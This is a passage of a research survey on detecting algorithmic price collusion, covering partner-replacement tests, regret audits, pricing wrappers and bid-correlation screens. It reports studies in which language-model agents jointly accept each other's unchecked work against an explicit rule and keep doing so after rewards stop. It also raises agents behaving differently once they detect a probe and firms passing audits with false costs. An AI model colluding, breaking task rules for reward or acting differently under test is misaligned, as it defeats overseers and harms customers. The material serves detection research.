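An investigator could also give one program a new rival. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained many pairs of Q-learning programs separately, then turned off learning and matched programs from different pairs. Δ had been between 0.70 and 0.87 during training, but with new rivals the programs on average competed as in the one-shot equilibrium. Each program had adapted to the peculiarities of its training partner. When the programs resumed learning, collusion returned, but only after a very large number of rounds.

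Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same with 2,000 random pairings. On a scale like Δ but based on prices, the average fell from 0.669 to 0.134. For these programs, a sharp drop in prices against a new rival is good evidence that the high price depended on the original pairing.

But Eschenbaum and colleagues also trained programs that could see only their own last price. Those that had learned to earn high profits earned almost exactly as much with a new rival. Replacing a rival would therefore fail to detect the kind of program Courthoud studied.

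### Language models and their memory

Language models can carry a shared habit over to a new partner. Cahyono (2026) tested this outside markets in *Sticky Collusion*. Two agents each check a piece of code for bugs, exchange messages and then accept or reject each other's work. They may accept only after reading the other agent's complete log, but the logs are at least 2,000 characters long and a message can hold only 200, so the rules always require them to reject. However, the agents earn points when their verdicts are right, and accepting usually earns more.

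Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept. Agents that never received a reward never both accepted. He took 15 pairs from each of three models, saved their histories once both agents had accepted for the second time, and resumed each history with one thing changed, usually for five more episodes. The table shows how often both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
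|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
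| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Past messages deleted, reward stops | 0% | 100% | 45% |

Removing the incentive made little difference to two of the models. Wiping both agents' memories ended the behaviour in all three models, but deleting only some of their contents usually did not. When Cahyono made it possible to send complete logs, the agents read them and rejected nearly all the faulty work he had planted.

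The zeros for replacing one agent are misleading because they reflect the newcomer, which never accepted. The remaining agent still accepted in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. Joint acceptance returned while the reward continued. Within five episodes, both agents had accepted at least twice in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always reached this point, with or without an experienced agent. Joint acceptance also returned when the newcomer was a different model.

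After the reward stopped without notice, GPT-6-Luna agents still paired with their original partners accepted a summary 88% of the time. If two agents each did so independently at that rate, both would accept in 77% of episodes, and the observed figure was 78%. This looks more like two agents with the same habit than a pair that depends on each other. Cahyono considers accepting a summary a reasonable adaptation to an impossible rule, and is more concerned that the agents kept doing it after the reward stopped.

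The results may not hold for other tasks. When five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had stopped nearly ended the behaviour, with both agents accepting in only 1 of 25 episodes.

Replacing a partner is therefore a much less reliable test for language models than for Q-learners. The joint outcome may disappear even if the remaining agent hasn't changed. If the outcome persists, the new agent may have learned the same habit from the same reward. An investigator should look at the remaining agent's outputs separately and compare how quickly the outcome returns with how quickly two new agents reach it.

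In markets, a replacement seller may not start at a competitive price. Cahyono also replaced one GPT-6-Luna seller in three markets where prices had settled near the joint-profit level. The new sellers opened well above that level, so the replacement broke the pattern by raising prices.

### Natural experiments in markets

Outsiders can sometimes use events that change one seller's price for reasons unrelated to its rival. Suppose a seller charges 1.57 for a week because it has to clear damaged stock, while its rival's costs and the public conditions stay the same. A rival that only wanted to maximise its profit that week would charge 1.51. Dropping from 1.70 to 1.47 instead would reduce the rival's profit by less than 1%, so the observer would need a very accurate estimate of demand to tell the difference. The evidence would be clearer if the rival stayed at 1.47 after the first seller had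 returned to 1.70, because the rival's most profitable price for that week would then be 1.57.

The observer should also check weeks when the first seller raised its price. If the rival cut its price in those weeks too, the cuts may be a general response to disturbance, like the one Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found.

Such evidence requires detailed data. Clark and Ershov point out that coordination lasts only if firms can quickly detect and punish undercutting, and software can do both much faster than people. A price war that lasts ten minutes will not appear in a record of daily prices.

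Differences between markets can also serve as a natural experiment. In 2024, Harrington proposed a test for cases where several firms use software from the same outside developer. The average price among adopters should rise with the number of adopters if the firms coordinated their decisions to adopt the software, but not if they decided independently. Such a rise could support a claim that the developer and its customers had an agreement, but it would not show whether anyone punishes price cuts.

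### Limits of probing

A search for punishment will miss high prices that do not depend on it, such as those in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' market. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learning programs can also settle on high prices without rewarding or punishing each other.

Outsiders can rarely force a price cut in a real market or replace one of the sellers. A competition authority with legal powers could demand a copy of a program, test it separately and vary settings such as the randomness of a language model's answers. But the copy would need the original's memory. In Cahyono's experiment, agents without their histories followed the rule, so anyone testing fresh copies would have found nothing wrong.

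An agent may also behave differently during a test. Lee and Park warn that questions about hypothetical rival actions may not work on agents that adapt their reasoning once they detect a probe. In a market where nobody has ever charged less than 1.70, a sudden rival price of 1.20 might reveal the test. Investigators could use more ordinary prices, but these may never trigger the punishment they are looking for.

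## Auditing one agent's record for missed profit

A regulator that cannot stage a price cut can still examine the choices a seller has already made. A seller that is competing should not keep passing up price changes that would earn it more. If both sellers in the two-seller market charge 1.70, each earns 0.304 a round, but either could have earned 0.321 by charging 1.57 while the other stayed at 1.70. A seller might miss this for a week, but if it keeps charging 1.70 for a year, it is either bad at setting prices or has some reason to keep them high.

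Researchers call the missed gain "regret". To calculate it, an auditor keeps the rivals' prices as they were and works out what the seller would have earned at other prices. The calculation leaves out how rivals would have reacted, so regret at a price of 1.70 is 0.017 a round whether a cut would have started a price war or drawn no response. A regret audit can therefore flag a seller that keeps its price high because of a credible threat from rivals. Courthoud's retraining test would miss such a seller.

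### Two measures of regret

Best-in-hindsight regret compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned over the whole record:

$$R_{\text{fixed}} = \max_{p}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(p) - u_t(p_t)\right]$$

Here *p*ₜ is the price the seller charged in round *t*, and *u*ₜ(*p*) is the profit it would have made in that round at price *p*. The no-regret algorithms described earlier keep regret small.

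Calibrated regret allows a different replacement for each price the seller used:

$$R_{\text{cal}} = \max_{\sigma}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\right]$$

The rule *σ* assigns a replacement to every price. For example, it could replace 1.70 with 1.57 wherever the seller charged it and leave the seller's other prices unchanged.

The two measures can give different results when a seller has information about demand. Suppose a seller can predict which rounds will have weak demand (*a*₀ = 1 instead of 0) and lowers its price to 1.30 in those rounds. Its rival always charges 1.70, and the only prices available are 1.30, 1.57 and 1.70.

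| Round | Demand | Price charged | Profit at 1.30 | Profit at 1.57 | Profit at 1.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 1.70 | 0.238 | 0.321 | 0.304 |
| 2 | Weak | 1.30 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| 3 | Weak | 1.30 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.038 |

The seller earned 0.304 + 0.066 + 0.066 = 0.436. The best single price, 1.57, would have earned 0.421, so best-in-hindsight regret is (0.421 − 0.436) / 3, or −0.005. It is negative because the seller earned more than any single price would have. But replacing 1.70 with 1.57 in the first round would have added 0.017, so calibrated regret is 0.017 / 3, or about 0.006. The profit from predicting weak demand offsets the overpricing in best-in-hindsight regret but not in calibrated regret.

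Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, use a similar example to argue that audits should test calibrated regret. Their two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and each buyer's valuation of each product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. The second seller charges 0.66. The first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. It earns about 0.1780 per buyer this way. The best single price would earn 0.1773, so the first seller has no best-in-hindsight regret, but it would earn more by charging 0.60 wherever it now charges 0.66.

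### High prices without best-in-hindsight regret

Even sellers with no private information can keep prices high and pass a test of best-in-hindsight regret. In the basic market that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues analysed, the cheaper seller makes the whole sale. Suppose two sellers always charge the same price, which varies from round to round in the pattern described earlier and averages 0.74 against a monopoly price of 1. They split every sale, so each earns 0.37 a round.

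A seller that switched to a fixed price would win only when the other charged more. The earlier calculation shows that it would earn at most 0.37 a round on average, so neither seller has any best-in-hindsight regret. But a seller that always charged slightly less than it was about to would win every sale and double its profit. Each seller's calibrated regret is therefore about 0.37 a round, equal to its current average profit.

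These two sellers would need some way to keep their prices matched. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, prove that a single seller can produce high prices by manipulating a rival that uses an ordinary learning program. The market in their proof never changes, and neither seller has private information. The learner uses a common kind of no-regret algorithm that rarely posts a price whose total profit so far is well below another's. Because it relies on running totals, it reacts slowly when its rival changes behaviour, and the rival can exploit that delay. Both sellers charge more than the equilibrium price in a constant fraction of rounds and earn more than they would under competition, yet the best-in-hindsight regret of both shrinks to zero.

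Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews the theory behind the difference. If every seller's calibrated regret vanishes, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller would gain by departing from a mediator's private recommendation. If only best-in-hindsight regret vanishes, prices approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no seller would gain by opting out before hearing the recommendation. In the matched-price example, a seller gains nothing by opting out in advance, but one told to charge 0.80 would gain by charging 0.79.

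Prices are guaranteed to be competitive only if every seller passes the audit. In the earlier example of a learner facing a seller that prices at random, an audit would clear the learner despite its high price and flag only the random seller, which gives up most of the profit it could have made. Xu and colleagues also prove that bidders can correlate their bids without adding to anyone's calibrated regret, so auditing sellers one at a time can miss such correlation.

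### What the audit requires

Hartline, Long and Zhang start from the principle that a seller is not colluding if it responds nearly as well as it can to the market it faces. A seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do, even if they all react to the same news. Hotels in a business district, for example, all charge more during the week because they know demand is higher then.

The audit needs a transcript that records, for every round, the price the seller posted, how much it sold, and the probabilities with which its program chose among all possible prices. An outside observer rarely sees one firm's sales and almost never sees the probabilities behind its prices, so an authority would have to require sellers to keep and hand over these records. The seller must also show that it drew its prices from the stated probabilities, which Hartline and colleagues say it could do with cryptography.

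The probabilities let the auditor estimate sales at prices the seller did not charge. If the program posted price *p* with probability *π*ₜ(*p*) and sold *x*ₜ, the estimate is

$$\hat{x}_t(p) = \begin{cases} x_t/\pi_t(p) & \text{if the seller posted } p \text{ in round } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a program charges 1.57 in a tenth of rounds and sells to 56% of customers at that price. The auditor enters 0.56 / 0.1 = 5.6 for those rounds and zero for the rest, so the average over all rounds is 0.56. The estimate is right on average but very noisy for prices the program rarely charges.

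The auditor then estimates the gain from replacing each price *p* with each alternative *q*, picks the best *q* for every *p*, and adds up the gains:

$$\hat{R}(c) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_p \max_q \sum_t \pi_t(p)\left[\hat{u}_t(q) - \hat{u}_t(p)\right], \qquad \hat{u}_t(p) = (p-c)\,\hat{x}_t(p)$$

Here *û*ₜ(*p*) is the estimated profit at price *p* in round *t*. It depends on the seller's unit cost *c*, which the auditor may not know. The auditor therefore sets a range of believable costs and uses the one that gives the lowest regret. The seller passes if

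$$\min_c \hat{R}(c) + \delta \le 2r, \qquad \delta = k\bar{p}\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}}+1\right)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2k^2/\alpha)}{T}}$$

Here *r* is the regret the authority will tolerate, *k* is the number of possible prices, *p̄* is the highest price and *α* is the permitted chance of error. The smallest probability the program gives any price is *π*_min, which is assumed to be the same in every round. The margin *δ* puts the burden of proof on the seller, because a program that hardly experiments has a large margin and fails even if it prices competitively.

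For the test to be reliable, the number of rounds must reach

$$T = 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\bar{p}}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}}+1\right)^2$$

In the two-seller market, an authority might want to catch a regret of 0.017, the gain each seller misses at a price of 1.70, and so set *r* at 0.0085. With 15 possible prices from 1.43 to 1.97, each posted at least 1% of the time, and a 5% chance of error, the formula calls for about 2.2 trillion rounds of data. At one price a second, that would take more than 70,000 years. This amount is enough even in the worst case, so a practical test might need much less, but Hartline and colleagues have not shown how much less.

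A firm whose software does not experiment enough can add random prices. To give each of the 15 prices a 1% chance, the software would pick one at random in 15% of rounds. If the rival charged the competitive price, this would cost the firm about 3% of its profit. An honest firm could probably accept that loss, though it may not want its customers to see the random prices.

### Prices the seller never posts

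The 2024 audit fails any seller that rules out some prices, even for harmless reasons. For example, a shop might always charge 2.99 and never 3.00, or know that a certain price would be a bad idea. The refined 2025 audit no longer requires sellers to give every price some probability. It measures pessimistic regret, the highest calibrated regret that is compatible with the data.

The auditor estimates sales as before for prices the program might have posted. For a price the program would never have posted, the auditor uses the estimate for the nearest lower price it might have posted, since raising a price should not increase sales. If there is no such lower price, the auditor assumes every customer would have bought. The remaining steps are unchanged, so the auditor adds up the best replacements, chooses the most favourable cost in the range, adds the error margin and compares the result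 with 2*r*.

This helps a seller that uses many prices and skips a few between them, but not one that always charges the same price. Suppose a competitive seller with a known cost of 1.00 always charges 1.47, sells to 47% of customers and earns 0.22. The auditor must assume the seller might have sold just as much at 1.92 and earned 0.43. The seller's pessimistic regret is then at least 0.21, over twelve times the regret of a seller that is really overcharging at 1.70. The language models that Lee and others found holding their prices steady would fail the audit in the same way, whatever price they held.

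Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit can be much more lenient without passing some sellers that have high regret. They also show that if a program changes its behaviour slowly, an auditor could estimate its probabilities from how often each price appeared over a stretch of rounds, instead of relying on stated ones. But nobody yet has a way to test from the data whether a program changes slowly enough, and the auditor would still need to know the seller's sales.

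The audit covers only what happened in one run. If a seller tosses a coin to choose between a colluding program and an honest one, and the honest one runs, the seller passes even though the colluding one could have run. Hartline and colleagues prove that data from a single run cannot reveal the regret of the program as a whole.

### Passing the audit with a higher cost

Using the most favourable cost can let sellers with high prices pass the audit. Hartline, Wang and Zhang tested this with the two sellers from the 2024 example, whose costs are 0.10 and 0.20. The sellers used a simple form of Q-learning that stores one score per price and nothing about the rival, so it cannot punish a price cut. Each of the 100 runs lasted a million rounds. Most settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive equilibrium. The sellers' profits were only about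 6% to 7% above the competitive level, which made the regret small and hard to detect.

At the first seller's true cost of 0.10, its estimated regret was about 0.012, so an audit with an example threshold of 0.006 would flag the seller. But when the range of allowed costs included 0.30, the lowest estimate fell to about 0.003 and the seller passed. Knowing demand perfectly would not have helped, because the true regret was also low at an assumed cost of 0.25. A seller with that cost facing a rival at 0.65 would do best to charge about 0.59, so a price of 0.60 looks like honest competition.

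These comparisons leave out the error margin. The programs experimented in 1% of rounds. If they spread those experiments evenly over the 19 possible prices, the formula gives a margin of about 150 after a million rounds. No seller in this market can earn 1 per round, so the full test would have failed every seller, honest or not. The simulations show that a wide cost range can hide high prices, but not that the audit works at a realistic scale.

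The programs in this experiment knew their true costs and still produced a record consistent with a higher cost. A firm could produce the same kind of record deliberately by entering a false cost into its software, and the audit cannot distinguish the two cases. A firm might also ignore information that would have led it to charge less. Hartline and colleagues suggest that outside suppliers of pricing software could be required to log the costs their customers enter, and that investigators could narrow the range of plausible costs by studying the industry. If they could establish that the first seller's cost was close to 0.10, the audit would reveal its regret. The audit therefore needs cost information, the same requirement that makes price benchmarks difficult, though a range is enough.

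### The same test on bids alone

In some auctions, the auditor does not need sales records or probabilities. When a government buys construction work by sealed bids, the lowest bidder wins and receives the amount it bid. If the government publishes all the bids afterwards, anyone can work out whether a firm would still have won with a different bid.

Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, used this to test for competition in Japanese auctions. A draft with nearly the same title (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2021) describes the data, which cover about 7,100 city auctions from 2004 to 2018 and 78,000 national ones from 2001 to 2006. The bidders were ordinary firms, but the test uses only their bids, so it would apply equally to software.

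In both sets of auctions, very few losing bids were just above the winning one. Winners could therefore have asked for slightly more and still won. Let *D*(*ρ*) be the share of auctions a firm would have won if all its bids had been higher by a fraction *ρ*. For a competing firm, whatever its costs, on average

$$D(0) \ge (1+\rho)\,D(\rho)$$

Suppose a firm bids the same amount in 1,000 auctions and wins 200. If bids 1% higher would have won 199, its revenue would have risen by about half a percent, and it would have had one job fewer to do. The higher bids would therefore have been more profitable whatever each job cost the firm, since doing fewer jobs would also have reduced its costs.

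Chassang and colleagues also asked whether firms should have bid less. In both sets of auctions, a bid 2% lower would have made a firm more than four times as likely to win. A firm might still have had good reason not to lower its bid if its cost was nearly as high. But a high cost also makes it more attractive to bid higher and win less often, so the two checks together rule out more innocent explanations than either does alone.

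In the city of Tsuchiura between 2007 and 2009, for example, cutting its bid by 2% would have raised a firm's average chance of winning from 22.6% to 66.2%. On a bid of 100, this cut would have raised the firm's expected profit unless the job cost at least 97. But raising bids by 0.08% would hardly have changed the chance of winning.

Chassang and colleagues then calculated the largest share of bids that could have been competitive under any costs and beliefs that fitted the data. This share was 87% when they considered only the small increase. Adding the 2% cut and a check for tied bids lowered it to 40%, assuming firms always charged at least 2.5% more than their costs. Both figures are upper limits with 95% confidence, so the true share may be lower.

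The auditor has to select auctions using only facts the firm knew before it bid. The auditor can limit the sample to one city or industry. If the sample includes only auctions the firm won, the firm's chance of winning in that sample is 100%, and its bids look too low only because the auditor knows how the auctions ended.

The results fit what is known about cartels in the data. Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms that bid in the national auctions. In three of them, the gap above the winning bid disappeared after the investigation began. It remained in the fourth group, suppliers of pre-stressed concrete, who at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time. Among the 30 most active firms in each set of auctions, the test found some uncompetitive bids by 18 firms in the city auctions and 24 in the national ones.

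A firm can fail the audit without colluding, for instance because it consistently misjudges its rivals. Chassang and colleagues doubt that simple errors explain the pattern, since random errors would fill the gap above the winning bid. They also assume that winning one contract does not change the cost of the next. This may be false for a busy firm, but being busy raises its costs and makes higher bids more attractive, so it does not explain why winners did not bid higher.

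Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A cartel could try to pass by placing its losing bids closer to the winning one, though Chassang and colleagues point out that the losers would then gain more by cutting their bids, which the test might also detect. Kawai and Nakabayashi found that after an intervention, firms' bids began to pass a different test for bid-rigging. The firms had apparently kept colluding but learned to hide the evidence.

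### A wrapper around the pricing program

Instead of auditing prices afterwards, an authority could require software that prevents regret from building up. Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, propose a "pricing wrapper", a second program that receives the pricing program's recommendation and decides what price to post. It keeps track of two kinds of regret for each cost *c* and posted price *p*:

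$$R_{p\to p'}^{c} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t:\,c_t=c,\;p_t=p}\left[\pi_t(p') - \pi_t(p)\right], \qquad R_{p\to \text{rec}}^{c} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t:\,c_t=c,\;p_t=p}\left[\pi_t(p^{\text{rec}}_t) - \pi_t(p)\right]$$

In these formulas *π*ₜ is profit in round *t*, not a probability. The first formula measures the gain from replacing *p* with another fixed price *p*′, and the second measures the gain from replacing it with the recommended price *p*^rec. Known learning methods can bring both gains towards zero. These methods occasionally try other prices, because the wrapper gets profit data only for the price it posts.

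Suppose two pricing programs always recommend 1.70. A wrapper that tries 1.57 earns 0.321 instead of 0.304, so it starts charging less than its program recommends. The rival's wrapper does the same, and their prices fall towards 1.47. But if a program can predict demand, following its recommendations earns more than any fixed price, so the wrapper mostly follows them. The authority doesn't have to understand or approve the pricing program, and a firm that already prices well should lose very little.

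Chassang and Ortner argue that programs inside such wrappers cannot collude through rewards and punishments. This result requires every seller to use a wrapper. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' market, a wrapped seller would still settle on a high price if it faced an unwrapped seller that posted random prices. The guarantee also holds only in the long run. Chassang and Ortner leave open how long the wrappers would take to bring prices down in a realistic market, and the data requirements of the Hartline audits suggest this could take a very long time.

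A wrapper can also interfere with legitimate plans, because it pushes a firm towards the price that earns the most in the current round. A new manufacturer may charge less than this to gain experience and lower its future costs. A firm with a backlog may charge more because each new order delays the others. The wrapper could take future profits into account, but then a firm could also count the cost of a price war as a reason not to cut its price. Chassang and Ortner give the example of a firm that promises to keep its prices high as long as its market share does not fall. Protecting market share can be a sensible goal for a manufacturer that needs scale, but the promise is also a warning to rivals that undercutting will start a price war.

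## Testing whether agents' outputs move together

Bidders can each bid as a competitor would while their bids rise and fall together, and audits of one agent at a time can miss this. Xu and colleagues worked out which tests can detect such bidding, looked for it in language models, and measured how closely the bids in a real automated auction move together.

### How matching bids cost the seller money

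In the two-bidder auction described earlier, each bid is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1, and the seller receives the higher one. The chance that two independent bids both fall below *b* is *b*², so the higher bid averages

$$E[\max] = \int_0^1 (1-b^2)\,db = \frac{2}{3}$$

Matching the bids lowers this average to 1/2. If one bidder bids 1 − *b* whenever the other bids *b*, the higher bid is never below 1/2 and averages 3/4.

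The seller collects only the highest bid, so it earns more when bids are far apart than when they are close together. For any given set of marginal distributions, perfect matching produces the lowest average revenue. Bidders who take turns bidding high would therefore pay more than honest competitors.

In a more realistic auction, part of each bid reflects public facts about the object, and no public information explains the rest. When bidders compete, the unexplained parts of their bids are independent of each other. Bidders who wanted to match theirs could agree on a secret key in advance. Each round, their programs would combine the key with public data to get the same random-looking number, then bid higher or lower accordingly, without exchanging another message. If two firms use the same language model, their bids may move together without a key, and without either firm knowing about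 the other, because both copies of the model read the same public data and may react to it in the same way.

Bidders who match their bids do not always gain what the seller loses. Suppose the object is worth 1 to each of two bidders, and an outsider always bids 0.9. If the two match their bids, the chance that at least one of them beats the outsider falls from 19% to 10%, and their joint profit falls from 0.0093 to 0.0050. But when the outsiders' bids also varied unpredictably, matching raised the group's profit in every configuration that Xu and colleagues simulated, although the group won less often.

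### Why one bidder's record is not enough

As with the coin-tossing sellers, a test that reads only one bidder's record has power equal to its false-positive rate. The proof takes one line, because matching leaves the distribution of each bidder's own history unchanged:

$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{matched}) = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{competitive}) = \alpha$$

Here *α* is the false-positive rate. The result holds for any degree of matching. In a simulation with 20,000 rounds and perfectly matched bids, a set of single-bidder tests flagged 2% of cases, within the 5% false-positive rate that Xu and colleagues allowed. A test that compared pairs of bidders flagged every case.

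The proof requires the common signal to be fresh each round. If the signal carries over from one round to the next, each bidder's bids will also resemble its own earlier bids. When half of the signal carried over, the correlation between a bidder's consecutive bids was 0.40, which a single-bidder test can easily detect. The correlation would still be ambiguous evidence, because an honest bidder whose private estimate changes slowly would produce the same pattern.

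The conduct tests described earlier use several sellers' prices and sales, and the test by Chassang and colleagues uses rivals' bids. Xu and colleagues therefore overstate the gap when they say that every empirical method they know of for detecting algorithmic collusion compares one agent's prices with a competitive benchmark. The proof also covers only agents whose own bids look competitive. Most of the pricing agents in earlier experiments charged visibly more than the benchmark, so a price test can still detect them.

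Xu and colleagues' claim about audits of calibrated regret, the profit a bidder misses by not consistently replacing its bids with better ones, depends on the assumption in their model that honest bidders' unexplained variation is simply error. A matched bidder misses some profit because it would earn more by following only part of the common signal. But under this assumption honest bidders miss even more, so an audit lenient enough to pass them would also pass matched bidders. If the variation instead came from private information that honest bidders used well, they would have almost no regret and the audit might work. Xu and colleagues checked the comparison between matched and honest bidders' regret in simulations but have not proved it in general.

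### The pairwise test

To detect matched bids, an auditor has to compare bidders with each other:

1. Predict each bidder's bids from public data.
2. Subtract the prediction from each actual bid to get a residual.
3. Correlate two bidders' residuals over the rounds in which both took part.
4. Shuffle one bidder's residuals among the rounds, recalculate the correlation, and repeat this many times.

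Shuffling keeps each bidder's residuals but breaks any link between the two bidders, so the results show how large a correlation can arise by chance. A formula can replace the shuffling. For a correlation *r* over *n* rounds, the Fisher statistic is

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{1+r}{1-r}\right)\sqrt{n-3}$$

and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, applied this test to contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas for seal coating, a treatment that extends the life of a road. They predicted each firm's bids from factors such as its distance from the site and how busy it was. Of 23 pairs of firms, four had significant correlations, when chance alone would produce about one. Only one of those four pairs had bid against each other often (67 times), and its correlation was −0.52 (*z* = −4.66). One of the two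 firms was the largest in the market, and its owner had received a prison sentence for bid rigging in the 1980s.

The negative correlation fits a traditional cartel, in which one firm deliberately bids to lose when it is the other's turn to win. Xu and colleagues' matched bidders would have a positive correlation instead, so an auditor has to look for correlations of either sign.

Innocent firms can also fail the test. If two firms get a quote from the same subcontractor and a third does not, the first two firms' residuals will rise and fall together. In their first attempt, Bajari and Ye found many suspicious pairs. Local contractors who heard about the pattern suggested a missing factor, familiarity with each state's regulations, and adding it removed most of the suspicious correlations. Bajari and Ye then compared the profit margins implied by competition and by collusion with what two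 industry experts considered plausible. They found competition far more likely, even for the pair with the correlation of −0.52.

Pairwise tests can also miss collusion. *Identification and Inference in First-Price Auctions with Collusion* (Schurter, 2023) shows that colluders can bid less than they would under competition while keeping their bids independent. In its example, two of three bidders collude, and each bids half of what the object is worth to it. A colluder who values the object at 0.60 bids 0.30. An investigator who assumes competition would conclude that the bidder valued it at 0.50, and would find nothing odd about the pair.

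Schurter's solution is to check whether the inferred value changes when competition increases for an unrelated reason. If a fourth bidder joins, the colluder raises its bid to 0.40, and the investigator now infers a value of 0.56. A new rival should not change what the object is worth to anyone else, so the change in the inferred value reveals the collusion. Sellers can create similar variation themselves by changing the minimum bid. In timber auctions in British Columbia, Schurter found that four of the most active firms were not bidding competitively, and estimated that their conduct reduced the seller's revenue at a typical auction by 6.6%.

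### Agents built on the same language model

Xu and colleagues tested whether language models match their bids without being told to. They gave each of 20 models, from 19 developers, three different sets of instructions, which made 60 bidding agents. The agents bid on the same series of invented orders for 200 rounds at each of five temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

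Each order had six public features, such as its size and urgency. Agents that respond to the same feature will bid alike even without coordinating, so the result depends on how thoroughly the auditor controls for those features. The table shows average residual correlations at a temperature of 0.3.

| What the auditor allows for | Two agents on the same model | Two agents on different models |
|---|---|---|
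| Two features, straight-line effects | 0.110 | 0.023 |
| All six features, straight-line effects | 0.059 | 0.000 |
| All six, with curves and interactions | 0.053 | 0.0001 |

In the last row, the auditor predicted each bid from rounds it had not used to fit its own model, so overfitting cannot explain the result. The 95% confidence interval for agents on the same model is 0.030 to 0.078. Sharing a model therefore made agents' bids move together slightly, even though their instructions differed. On average, the bids of agents on different models did not move together.

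A correlation of 0.053 is very small. Suppose two bidders' bids follow bell curves with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If their correlation is *ρ*, the higher bid averages

$$100 + 10\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}$$

This gives 105.64 for independent bidders and 105.49 for bidders with a correlation of 0.053, so the seller loses about 0.14%. An auditor would need about 2,800 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small in a single pair. With 200 rounds, the effect was visible only as an average over 60 pairs.

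Some models may behave quite differently from the average. The strictest auditor's figures for individual developers ranged from −0.05 to 0.17, although much of that range could be noise because the records are so short. Most of the models were small or old by 2026 standards, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

Higher temperatures weakened the link, as expected if each agent's own randomness breaks up a shared response. Under the strictest auditor, the correlation fell from 0.070 at a temperature of zero to roughly zero at 1.0 and above. The downward trend was statistically significant, but the correlation was clearly above zero only at 0.3. Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a minimum temperature. That would also make bids noisier, and nobody has tested whether it would protect sellers in a real market.

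### Innocent correlation in a real auction

Xu and colleagues studied Ethereum to find out how well the pairwise test would work in practice. Ethereum is a blockchain on which many computers jointly keep a public ledger. About every 12 seconds, the system picks one participant, the proposer, to add the next block of transactions. Most proposers sell this job to builders, who run software that assembles transactions into blocks and earns fees from them. Builders bid for the job, and intermediaries called relays pass the highest bid to the proposer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* that over 92.5% of blocks are produced this way.

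The data cover 24 days, 5,408 auctions, 39 builders and 77,684 bids. Public information left about 44% of the variation between bidders unexplained. Xu and colleagues correlated the residuals of every pair of builders that had bid in at least 1,000 of the same auctions. The 95th percentile of these correlations was 0.91, compared with 0.05 in shuffled data.

Some of these pairs belong to the same company, which is legal. Removing the known cases lowered the cut-off to 0.81. Removing pairs that submitted their bids at almost the same moment, and so may share equipment, lowered it to 0.50. An auditor who wants to flag no more than 5% of innocent pairs therefore needs a correlation cut-off somewhere between 0.50 and 0.81.

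A longer record does not remove a correlation that an innocent pair really has. Chance correlations shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√*N* as the number of rounds, *N*, grows, but if an innocent pair's true correlation is 0.50, the measured value will stay close to 0.50. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with 55 pairs that had met at least 3,000 times. When they increased the number of auctions used from 100 to 3,000, the cut-off fell from 0.15 to 0.03 in shuffled data, but only from 0.91 to 0.89 in the real data.

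The paper's estimate that the threshold is 20 to 32 times what chance alone would require assumes a record of 20,000 auctions. When the available data were shuffled for the paper, chance correlations across all the pairs reached about 0.09, which makes the threshold about six to nine times the chance level. That is still far too high for the ordinary test to be useful.

The threshold of 0.50 is less certain. Xu and colleagues have no independent proof that the remaining pairs are innocent, and if some are colluding, the true threshold for innocent pairs could be lower. It could be higher if some of the pairs removed for submitting together are really competitors.

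### Why honest builders bid alike

Builders' bids depend on the transactions available to them, many of which come from the same sources. Zhang and colleagues explain that traders called searchers bundle profitable transactions and send them to some or all builders. *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?* (Pahari and Canidio, 2025) notes that a transaction available to every builder should raise every bid by the same amount. An auditor can remove that effect by subtracting each auction's average bid from every bid in it. But a bundle that reaches only three builders raises only their bids, and there is no public record of who received it.

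Relays also broadcast the highest bid so far, with a short delay, so builders can respond to each other's bids within a single auction. This is ordinary competition, but it makes their bids rise together.

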